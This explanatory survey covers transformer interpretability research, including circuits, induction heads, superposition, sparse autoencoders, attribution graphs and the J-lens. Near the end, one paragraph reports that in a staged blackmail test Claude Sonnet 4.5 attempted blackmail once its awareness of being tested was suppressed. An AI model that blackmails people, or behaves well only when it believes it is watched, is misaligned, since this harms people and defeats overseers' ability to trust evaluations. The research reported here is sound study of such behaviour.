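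A normal transformer alternates attention layers with layers of neurons, called MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron). Elhage and colleagues had made little progress with MLP neurons in language models, so they studied models with only attention and zero, one or two layers. They also ignored biases (constants that a layer adds) and layer normalization (a rescaling step), which complicate the formulas more than the ideas. They rewrote the standard equations in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier to interpret.

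### A running sum that every layer shares

Each token starts as a vector x_0, its embedding. Every attention head in the first layer reads the vectors, computes a new vector of the same length for each position and adds it to what is already there:

x_1 = x_0 + Σ_h h(x_0)

The second layer does the same to x_1, and the unembedding matrix W_U then turns the final sum into logits. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. No layer processes the sum as a whole, so it works as a channel for passing information between layers.

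Suppose the residual stream has four numbers. If a token's embedding is (1, 0, 0, 0), one head adds (0, 2, 0, 0) and a later head adds (0, 0, 0, −1), the stream ends as (1, 2, 0, −1). The logits are the sum of W_U applied to the embedding and to each head's output, so a reader can calculate how much each head contributed. A reader can also calculate the direct connection between two distant layers. If a head writes to the second number with a weight of 2, and a head ten layers later reads that number with a weight of 0.5, the "virtual weight" between them is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

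Because every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream by matrix multiplication, one could rotate the stream's whole vector space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same output. In theory, therefore, a single coordinate of the stream needn't mean anything, unlike a neuron in InceptionV1. In 2023, Anthropic reported that some coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attributed this to the optimizer used in training.

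The stream is also crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier layers have 100 neurons for every number in the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up room by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. For these reasons, they preferred to study the weights that connect the layers instead of the contents of the stream.

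### Where a head looks and what it copies

In the usual description of attention, including Alammar's, a layer stacks its heads' outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum in which each head has its own output matrix, W_O. The heads in a layer therefore work independently.

Each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. They combine into two pairs:

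- W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, a single number, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij.
- W_OV = W_O W_V. The head's output at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j.

The first pair determines where the head takes information from, and the second determines what it takes and what it writes. In most of the paper's models, the stream has 768 numbers and each query, key and value has 64. W_QK and W_OV are therefore 768 × 768 matrices, but each can read only 64 directions of the stream, so many heads can work in parallel without interfering.

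Elhage and colleagues write the output as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x, where ⊗ is a tensor product. A mixes information across positions, while W_OV acts on the vector at each position. This formula is equivalent to the one with the sum.

### Multiplying out the paths

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so T = W_U W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so at best it learns how often one token follows another. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

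With one layer, the model is a product of three steps: embed, add the heads' outputs, unembed. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, just as u(1 + h)e = ue + uhe in ordinary algebra. They call this the path expansion:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E

Id is the identity matrix, which leaves information at its position, so the first term is the same as the zero-layer model. Each of the other terms represents one path from a token, through one head, to the logits.

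Multiplying out the matrices also makes their numbers readable. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the effect on one token's logit when the head attends to another token. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, is a table of the same size that gives the attention score between any two tokens. The attention weights still depend on the text through softmax, but one can run the model once, save those weights, and run it again with them fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens.

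Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In "Israel … K → nes", the head raises the logit of "nes" when the current token is "K" and "Israel" came earlier, because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset. In " Ralph … R → alph", the head completes a name from an earlier copy. The tokenizer has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" without one.

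### A head that predicts "keep it in bay"

The paper's best teaching example is a mistake in the model that a reader can find in the tables. In a small illustration, a model has one head and a vocabulary of six tokens ("keep", "it", "in", "at", "mind" and "bay"), and the text so far is "keep it in".

In the head's QK table, "in" and "at" each have a score of 3 with "keep", and every other score is 0. Softmax gives "keep" a weight of e^3 / (e^3 + 1 + 1) = 20.1 / 22.1 = 0.91. In the OV table, attending to "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", to help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", so the head adds 0.91 × 4 = 3.64 to each. The direct path adds 1 to "mind" after "in" and 1 to "bay" after "at".

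| Next token after "keep it in" | Direct path | Head | Logit | Probability | Probability without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mind | 1 | 3.64 | 4.64 | 71% | 35% |
| bay | 0 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 26% | 13% |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 13% |

The head doubles the probability of the right answer, but it also doubles the probability of "keep it in bay". After "keep it at", it raises "mind" in the same way. The head multiplies a number for "in" and "keep" by a number for "keep" and "mind", and it has no separate number for the three tokens together. A second head could fix this if one head linked only "in" to "keep" and raised only "mind", while the other linked only "at" to "keep" and raised only "bay". But most of the paper's models have only 12 heads per layer, and English has many such phrases.

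Elhage and colleagues often saw such bugs in trained one-layer models. They think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall, but did not measure how much it reduces accuracy. They valued the example as an early case of using interpretability to explain a model's failures.

### What the tables leave out

The paper describes a one-layer attention-only model as an "ensemble" of a bigram model and skip-trigram models. Other researchers have since pointed out that this isn't literally true. Suppose the vocabulary also contains the Python keyword "def", with a score of 8 and no effect on any logit. In the text "def keep it in", the weight on "keep" falls from 0.91 to 0.007, and the head adds 0.03 to "mind" instead of 3.64. The effect of "keep … in" now depends on a fourth token, which no list of three-token patterns can express. The paper mentions in passing that softmax makes every weight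 depend on all the earlier tokens, but its summary leaves this out.

Size is another problem. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model only in the way someone understands a giant linear regression or a large database. They know how it works, but nobody can hold it all in their head.

The paper found many sensible patterns by reading just the largest entries. But a large entry is only a reason to check the training data, not evidence that the model uses the pattern. In 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tested this approach on a one-layer transformer that also had an MLP layer. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" (as in "ACETYLCHOLINE") pointed to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Such weights arise because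 thousands of tokens share a stream of 256 numbers. Most of them do little harm because other paths outweigh them. Removing the 70% of weights that affected the output least raised the loss by only 0.01.

### Ten heads out of twelve

Many of the large entries in the one-layer model's tables showed copying, in which attending to a token raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure copying without reading billions of numbers. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. For an OV table, v is a weighted set of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to the tokens in this set raises the logits of the same set.

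A two-token table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, both positive, so it copies. A table with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) raises only the other token's logit, and its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Random tables have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Judged by their eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree, and the tables' largest entries suggested the same.

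The eigenvalue measure of copying can be wrong about individual tokens. A matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but attending to its first token lowers that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, not as a definition.

### Heads that build on other heads

With two layers, multiplying out gives one more kind of term, as (1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁ shows:

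T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E + Σ_{h1,h2} A^{h2}A^{h1} ⊗ W_U W_OV^{h2} W_OV^{h1} W_E

With 12 heads in each layer, this makes 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 paths through a pair of heads.

Second-layer heads read a stream that the first layer has already written to, and they can use the first layer's output in three ways:

- *V-composition.* The head's values contain what an earlier head wrote, so it passes on information that has already moved once. The pair then acts like one "virtual attention head". For example, two heads that each look one token back can together copy from two tokens back.
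- *K-composition.* What an earlier head wrote at a position affects the key there, and so affects whether a later head attends to that position.
- *Q-composition.* What an earlier head wrote at the current position affects the query, and so affects what the later head looks for.

V-composition accounts for the 144 pairs in the formula. Q- and K-composition occur inside the attention weights A^{h2}, so a reader has to expand the attention scores to see them. Both the query and the key are computed from x_1, which is x_0 plus the first layer's output. Multiplying out the score gives terms in which the first layer affects only the query, only the key, both, or neither.

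### An induction head, token by token

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, given a special start token followed by the meaningless text "lamp seven green lamp seven", it predicts "green". The simplest mechanism needs two heads, a previous-token head in the first layer and the induction head in the second. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes which token it found there.

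| Position | Token | Previous-token head writes | Induction head mostly attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | "after start" | start token | none |
| 2 | seven | "after lamp" | start token | none |
| 3 | green | "after seven" | start token | none |
| 4 | lamp | "after green" | position 2 | seven |
| 5 | seven | "after lamp" | position 3 | green |

At position 5, the steps are as follows:

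1. The induction head's query represents the current token, "seven".
2. Its keys represent what the previous-token head wrote at each position, not the tokens themselves. This is K-composition. The only match is position 3, which holds "after seven".
3. Suppose a match scores 5, the start token scores 2 and every other position scores 0. The weight on position 3 is then e^5 / (e^5 + e^2 + 4) = 148.4 / 159.8, or 93%.
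4. The OV circuit copies the token at position 3, so the logit of "green" rises.

At position 3 there is no earlier "green", so the start token gets the largest weight, 71%. Its value vector is small, and the head adds almost nothing.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at position 3 would contain "green" but nothing about the token before it. A copying head there can only rely on how often "green" follows "seven" in ordinary text, while an induction head uses what followed "seven" earlier in the current text. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a much stronger form of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts.

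### The evidence for induction heads

Elhage and colleagues first saw the pattern when they ran a trained two-layer model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Several second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next, such as a piece of the name "Dursley".

One famous paragraph is weak evidence, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also tests the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The model can't use statistics about which words go together, and the text is unlike anything in its training data. The heads still attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. This is strong evidence that they can perform induction, but it doesn't show that they do nothing else, because the test text contains only repetition.

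They also tested this account against the weights. If it is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the part of its QK circuit that uses the previous-token head should match each token with itself. Both should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did in every induction head. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues, so the result is still evidence for the account. According to a note that Olah added to the paper, several other researchers had reproduced the general results by February 2023.

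Elhage and colleagues had ignored the 144 paths through pairs of heads. To check whether these mattered in total, they removed paths of a chosen length:

1. Run the model and save all the attention weights.
2. Run it again with the saved weights, but add zeros to the stream in place of the heads' outputs. Save those outputs. The loss now reflects only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the saved weights, and add the outputs saved in step 2. These come from a stream that held only embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and the paths through one head.
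4. Run it again and add the outputs saved in step 3, which include the paths through two heads.

The loss changed little between steps 3 and 4, so virtual heads contributed little in this model. Most of the reduction in loss came from the second-layer heads. The test fixes the attention weights, so it doesn't measure the effects of Q- and K-composition. Virtual heads may also matter more in deeper models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

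One of the paper's diagrams wrongly suggested that K-composition with a single first-layer head was the only significant kind of composition. The diagram used the size of a product of matrices to measure how strongly each second-layer head uses each first-layer head. The error came from a shortcut in the team's software. Reversing the order of two matrices keeps some properties of their product, such as the sum of its diagonal, but can change its size. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), AB is all zeros but BA is not. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The paper's account of the induction mechanism still holds, but the model is more complicated than originally described.

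### When an attention pattern misleads

The 2019 dispute was about whether attention weights explain a model's answer. For attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues can identify when the weights do explain it. If a head works alone, its attention pattern shows where it took information from, and its OV circuit shows how that information affects the logits, but composition between heads causes three kinds of exception.

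With K-composition, the induction head's attention pattern shows where the head attends but not why. In the example above, the induction head attends from the second "seven" to "green" because "seven" came before "green" the first time. The first "seven" gets almost no weight, although the prediction depends on it. The previous-token head's pattern only links neighbouring tokens, so that head looks trivial, but the induction head can't work without it. Gradients may not reveal these dependencies, because softmax barely responds to small changes when one weight is already close to 1.

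Q-composition hides part of the reason a head attends to a token, because an earlier head has changed what the current position looks for. With V-composition, the information that moves may not have come from the token the head attends to. Alammar's line from "it" to "animal" in the fifth layer therefore doesn't show whether the head moves information about "animal".

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended between two unrelated words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and the later head seems to respond when countries don't match. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention weight on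 "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

The three kinds of composition describe only interactions between attention heads. In a full transformer, MLP layers also change the residual stream between heads, so an attention pattern can mislead in ways that the paper does not classify.

### Learning from the paper

The paper supports learners well. In its main interactive diagram, readers can select individual attention heads and hover over tokens to see where each one attends. The diagram scales each attention weight by the length of the value vector, much as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. One appendix lists every symbol with its shape and meaning, and another explains the tensor notation.

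The companion exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread come with written answers. Readers fill in the weights of working heads by hand, which is hard to do without understanding the mechanism. In the first exercise, two heads that attend to the previous token use an eighth of their capacity to form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. In a later exercise, readers build an induction head in a different way, called pointer arithmetic. If the model stores each position as an angle on a circle, 30 degrees per token, one head can find the earlier copy of the current token, say at position 2, and copy its angle of 60 degrees. The next head rotates that angle by 30 degrees and so attends to position 3, the token that came next. This works only in models that put position information into the residual stream, and many don't.

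Anthropic also released a series of videos, which it describes on its site as "very rough informal talks". *Transformer Circuits*, an AI Alignment Forum post published when the paper came out, highly recommended the whole series as an introduction to the research. According to a comment under the post, the paper covers roughly the first half of the videos.

The paper also has weaknesses as a first text. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, calls it the coolest paper he has worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". The tensor products are the clearest example. They make the path expansion compact, but a newcomer can follow every result up to induction heads with the formula Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, which one of the exercise answers also uses. The most important limitation is that the paper leaves out MLP layers, which hold about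 two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with these layers, so the paper's methods can explain less than a third of such a model. Students who know only this paper may think that transformers are easier to interpret than they are.

Nanda responded with a three-hour video in which he reads the paper aloud and says which parts matter, which are a waste of time and which he expects to replicate. Readers' comments on the LessWrong version of *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* suggest that this helped. One reader had tried the paper before with little success, and found it most useful to learn that the tensor products could be skipped. Another still had trouble with induction heads and wanted more examples. Nanda also discusses the paper and two later ones in a spoken interview (Filan, 2023).

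Other guides shorten the mathematics or replace it with practice. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) covers the main formulas and the three kinds of composition in a few pages. Fruit of Preterition, a personal blog, has simpler exercises that end with the reader designing an induction head. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of research projects for learners, includes the question of whether adding an MLP layer fixes the skip-trigram bugs, a natural next question after working through "keep it in bay".

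Courses use other reading to fill the paper's gap on MLP layers. In *Formulation*, notes for a class at Northeastern University, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) teach the paper between a primer with standard notation and a paper that extends the analysis of weights to MLP layers. They ask students whether the Anthropic paper's intuition or the primer's concreteness makes the content clearer. A new student would probably do best to read the paper only as far as the one-layer model, do the first exercise, and then return for induction heads.

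### What researchers still use

The residual stream, the QK and OV circuits and composition remain standard tools. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the study of induction heads to larger models. Researchers also still experiment on small attention-only models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used a two-layer one to study how heads take on different roles during training.

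Fixing the attention weights makes a model's computation linear, but it leaves out why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission made Anthropic's earlier diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku useless for many prompts. For example, when the model completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the diagram showed only that the model had attended to "Sally".

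Their solution goes back to W_QK. They write the vectors at both positions as sums of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this decomposition revealed a more general form of the induction mechanism. Earlier heads copy information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and later heads attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names common for aunts.

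Luger and colleagues found an induction head that works on sound. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and predicts a line break. Its QK circuit matches rhymes instead of tokens, while its OV circuit copies as in an ordinary induction head. This is easy to see because the two circuits can be studied separately.

The paper's treatment of the single head as the natural unit has held up less well. Luger and colleagues describe one head with at least three unrelated functions. It links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and helps track line length. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence that models also spread single functions over several heads, and even several layers. They trained a substitute for an attention layer out of many learned features. When each feature could use only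 one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They also found signs that models learn links between where they attend and what they copy. The split into W_QK and W_OV is still algebraically exact, but researchers may have to study the two together to learn what a head does.

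## The Transformer Circuits Thread after its first paper, 2022 to 2026

On the thread's front page, Anthropic's researchers explain why they publish on their own site. They think interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles, and they cite Distill's activation atlases as a striking example. They would once have submitted such work to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus, they followed the example of the machine learning researcher David Ha, who simply makes websites for research projects, as he did for *World Models*.

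By July 2026 Anthropic's feed listed 54 posts, not counting a link to the old Circuits thread, and 19 of them were collections of small updates. A few of the others introduce the ideas needed to understand the rest.

### Induction heads in larger models

The thread's first paper found induction heads in two-layer models without neurons. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues asked whether these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A model with a loss of 2.6 at token 50 and 2.2 at token 500 scores −0.4. The score is negative because the extra text made the later token easier to predict.

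They followed this score through training. In models with two or more layers, it improved abruptly during a short window early on, when induction heads also formed and the loss curve had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such change. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change and offer six lines of evidence that induction heads caused the improvement.

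| Evidence | Models | How much it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The heads and the jump in the score appear together | Small and large | A correlation. Some other change could cause both |
| If each key can mix in the previous token's key, one layer is enough for induction, and one-layer models then show the jump too | Small | Stronger, because the researchers intervened, though the altered keys may help in other ways |
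| Switching off induction heads in a trained model removes much of its in-context learning | Small | The most direct evidence, and clearest in models without MLP layers |
| Some heads that copy repeated text also link a phrase to its translation, or an item to an earlier one of the same category | Large | The heads can do more than copy, but their share of the total is unknown |
| A QK circuit that matched similar tokens instead of identical ones would allow looser kinds of induction | Small | An argument from the mechanism, not a measurement |
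| Most measurements change smoothly from small to large models | Small and large | An extrapolation |

Olsson and colleagues rated their case as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones. Later researchers found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match rhymes or the names of relatives, which fits the idea of looser induction. But the paper's in-context learning score counts any improvement in prediction from earlier text, including from picking up its topic or language. Most people now use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and a head that matters a great deal for one of these could matter little for the other.

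### Five features in two dimensions

The Circuits thread had proposed superposition in 2020 to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to watch it happen. The input x is a list of n features, each usually zero and otherwise somewhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

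x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i and x′_i is the model's reconstruction of x_i. When the model compresses five features into two numbers, each feature can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. If the features are active nearly all the time, the model keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are zero 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stores all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

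Neighbouring arrows are then 72° apart, and arrows that aren't neighbours are 144° apart. Suppose every arrow has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Multiplying by WᵀW gives 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.31 for each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 also removes the neighbours' overlap, but it lowers feature 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the arrows to 1.20 makes up for this by increasing every product by a factor of 1.45, so that a bias of −0.45 gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

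The same settings handle other inputs less well:

| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Feature 1, at 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feature 1, at 0.5 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at 1 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 3, both at 1 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

Features 1 and 3 together produce the worst error. Their arrows add up to a point on feature 2's arrow, so the output contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explanation for lay readers, uses the same pentagon and warns that "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

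Such collisions matter less as features become rarer. If each of the five features is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in 20% of the inputs where any is active. At 1%, this falls to 2%. Storing all five then causes occasional errors, while storing only two always loses the other three.

The toy model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues said that whether superposition also occurs in large language models is an empirical question. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a passage in which they hoped that the toy models were useful proxies and proposed to judge them by whether their predictions held in real networks.

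### Recovering the features

If a layer stores features as overlapping directions, reading its neurons one at a time won't show them, but a second network might find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. Training pushes it to reproduce the layer's activations x while using few of its own units f:

- f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)
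- x̂ = W_d f + b_d
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The columns of W_d are the directions, and the last term adds a penalty of λ per unit of activation. In the pentagon, the autoencoder could reproduce a point at distance 1 along feature 1's arrow with 1 unit of feature 1, or with 1.62 units each of features 2 and 5, which add up to the same point. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favors the first, which is simpler and correct. But the penalty favors the wrong description when features 1 and 3 collide. Together they land 0.62 of the way along feature 2's arrow, and describing that point as feature 2 gives a penalty of 0.62λ instead of 2λ. A wider layer leaves more room between directions, so collisions do less damage there.

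In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer and extracted thousands of features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. The article lets readers browse the features with the texts that activate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues outside Anthropic, reported the same approach. In May 2024 Anthropic extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

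Hopes for these dictionaries have since fallen. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different maps, and that a feature labelled "God" might fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on unrelated text. Attempts to use the maps for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. This is an outsider's summary, but some insiders acted on a similar view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems where they could measure progress. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and found that the usual average scores often can't distinguish features that reflect learned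 computation from those that don't.

A feature's label can mislead even when its meaning looks clear. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to be for colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

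They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of look-alike features and asked it to rank them by which would change a given answer. A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature, which are the usual basis for a label. Adding the later features that each one connects to lowered the score to 0.381, and the best result with all the information was 0.355. Ten groups are a small sample, but 0.457 is only slightly better than guessing.

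### From a prompt to an answer

Two papers of March 2025 use features to trace how a model answers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream before an MLP layer and predicts what that layer and the later MLP layers will write, using few features at a time.
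2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is the *replacement model*, with features where the neurons were. It chooses the same next token as the original only about half the time.
3. For one prompt, copy the attention weights from the original model and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error terms. The output now matches exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the answer. With the attention weights fixed, these contributions are simple sums. Drop the small ones, and draw the rest as an *attribution graph*.
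5. Group and label the features by hand, then test the story by changing those features in the original model.

The researchers begin with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both groups feed into features that make "Austin" more likely. A weaker path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", presumably because the two names often appear together.

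A made-up example shows how such a graph leads to a prediction. Suppose the "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from Texas, 0.6 from "say a capital" and 0.3 directly from "Dallas", and subtracts a threshold of 1. Its activation is 1.1. Without Texas, the inputs sum to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive. The graph therefore predicts that Texas is necessary and that the direct input from "Dallas" won't produce the answer alone. Lindsey and colleagues tested their version by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlighted another of their findings, that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

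The researchers reported getting a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the successes. The error terms stand for unexplained computation, and the graph leaves out inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. Because the method copies the attention weights, it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later addressed in part. A transcoder can also give the right output by a different route from the original layer. Anthropic published a toy example of this in August 2025, summarized as "When transcoders go awry".

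If one wiring diagram for all prompts replaced the separate graphs, it would contain many large connections that do nothing. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, many of the weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the features they connect were never active together.

### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious recent article. It draws on a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many brain processes can read. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

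Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream there on the final residual stream at the same or a later position:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The average runs over positions and one thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the usual unembedding matrix ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say them, now or later. Suppose an activation encodes "spider". In a question about legs, strengthening it raises the logit of "eight" by 1.8 and the logit of "spider" by 0.9. In two other texts, it raises only "spider", again by 0.9. Averaged over the three texts, the increase is 0.9 for "spider" and 0.6 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first. A calculation on the leg question alone would rank "eight" first.

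The researchers call the combinations of a few such word directions the J-space, and they claim that the model reasons with it. The best evidence for this comes from interventions. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to a question about legs from 8 to 6. A single swap from "France" to "China" changed the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but failed at summaries, rhymes and multi-step reasoning. Given a Spanish passage, it continued in good Spanish but called the language French and named the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.

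The main interactive figure covers one short prompt, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to count to five and "introspect deeply". A table shows the top word at every layer and token, and hovering reveals more. Readers can pin a word of their choice and follow its rank through the layers. While the model counts, "halfway" and "done" appear in the middle layers, though neither is in the prompt or the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they switch to the next token. Scrolling through the layers shows readers how selective the paper's still pictures are. But readers cannot change which prompts are averaged over or how many words are allowed in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues call the second choice somewhat arbitrary.

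They also describe the lens as imperfect. It finds only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, although they offer extensions for longer phrases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and they released an improved version three months after the paper. Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

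The safety results are the hardest to assess. In a staged blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it wrote anything. When the researchers removed those words, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. This suggests that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising a test. But removing the words may have pushed the model into a state it would never reach by itself, a concern Wiegreffe and Pinter also had about altered attention weights.

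### The case for reading neurons again

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the Circuits thread who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. He blames the mixed neurons of InceptionV1 mostly on poor architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had previously found almost none. He thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it.

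He also estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. His earlier project at OpenAI had explained only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures aren't comparable. The closest comparison is in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, though the tools and standards still differ. Nanda objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.

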